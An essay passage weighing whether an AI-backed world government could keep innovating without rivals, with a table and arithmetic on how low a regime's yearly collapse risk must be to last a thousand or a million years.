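An AI-backed world government could also organise competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that businesses and politicians could still compete in a future that people had chosen. Several teams of AI researchers might work on the same problem, or provinces might try different school systems, while the central government kept its monopoly on force.

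A world government could do some good by ending some kinds of competition, because it could ban practices that help one group win but leave almost everyone worse off. Early farming may have been one such practice. According to Assadi, early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won the fights over territory. Most people would probably not have chosen that change.

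Recent experience does not show that AI can innovate without rivalry, because the AI discoveries of 2026 came mainly from companies racing one another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same mathematical conjecture, open since the late 1970s, on the same day in November. A single laboratory might have found a proof anyway, but without a close rival it might have spent less money or taken longer.

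Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof whether or not the government likes the result, but it can't give the same assurance that a new constitution will work well for two centuries. Comparisons between countries have often served to test institutions. Provincial trials could partly replace them, but only if the rulers allowed fair comparisons and acted on unwelcome results. In October 2026 Hanson wrote that without new ways to make cultures adapt, "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

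The unremovable ruler in the model is also safe from any invention, while an actual world government might not be. It might have to ban AI better than its own, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, though it could still welcome a new vaccine or a better battery. But if AI did most of the research, a ban on better AI would eventually slow progress in everything else. Rulers would then have much the same reason to block change as the tsars who feared railways.

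### How low would the risk have to be?

If a regime's risk of falling is the same every year, it has an even chance of lasting t years when that annual risk is about 0.69 divided by t. The last column of the table uses a risk of 0.4% a year, the figure invented earlier for a rigid regime without a rival.

| Time | Annual risk for an even chance of lasting that long | Chance of lasting that long at 0.4% a year |
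|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.7% | 67% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 2% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% | Almost zero |
| 1 million years | 0.00007% | Almost zero |

For an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to cut its yearly risk of collapse from 0.4% to about 0.00007%, a factor of nearly 6,000. That limit covers every possible cause, including rebellion, software failure and natural disaster. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. That is about 0.0001% a year, which already exceeds the limit. They expect an AI civilisation to be much sturdier, because it would not catch human diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

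Nobody could confirm such a low risk just by watching the regime survive. As a rule of thumb, if something has lasted n years without failing, its annual risk of failure could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. A regime that had lasted a thousand years could still have an annual risk of about 0.3%. Ruling out an annual risk above 0.00007% would take more than four million years without a collapse. Confidence that a regime would last a million years would have to come from understanding how its AI systems worked, and current methods for doing that are imperfect.

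A thousand years is a much more modest target, requiring a risk of about 0.07% a year, roughly a sixth of the 0.4% in the table. A regime that lasted that long would beat the Ottoman dynasty's record by almost four centuries, and about forty generations would live under it.
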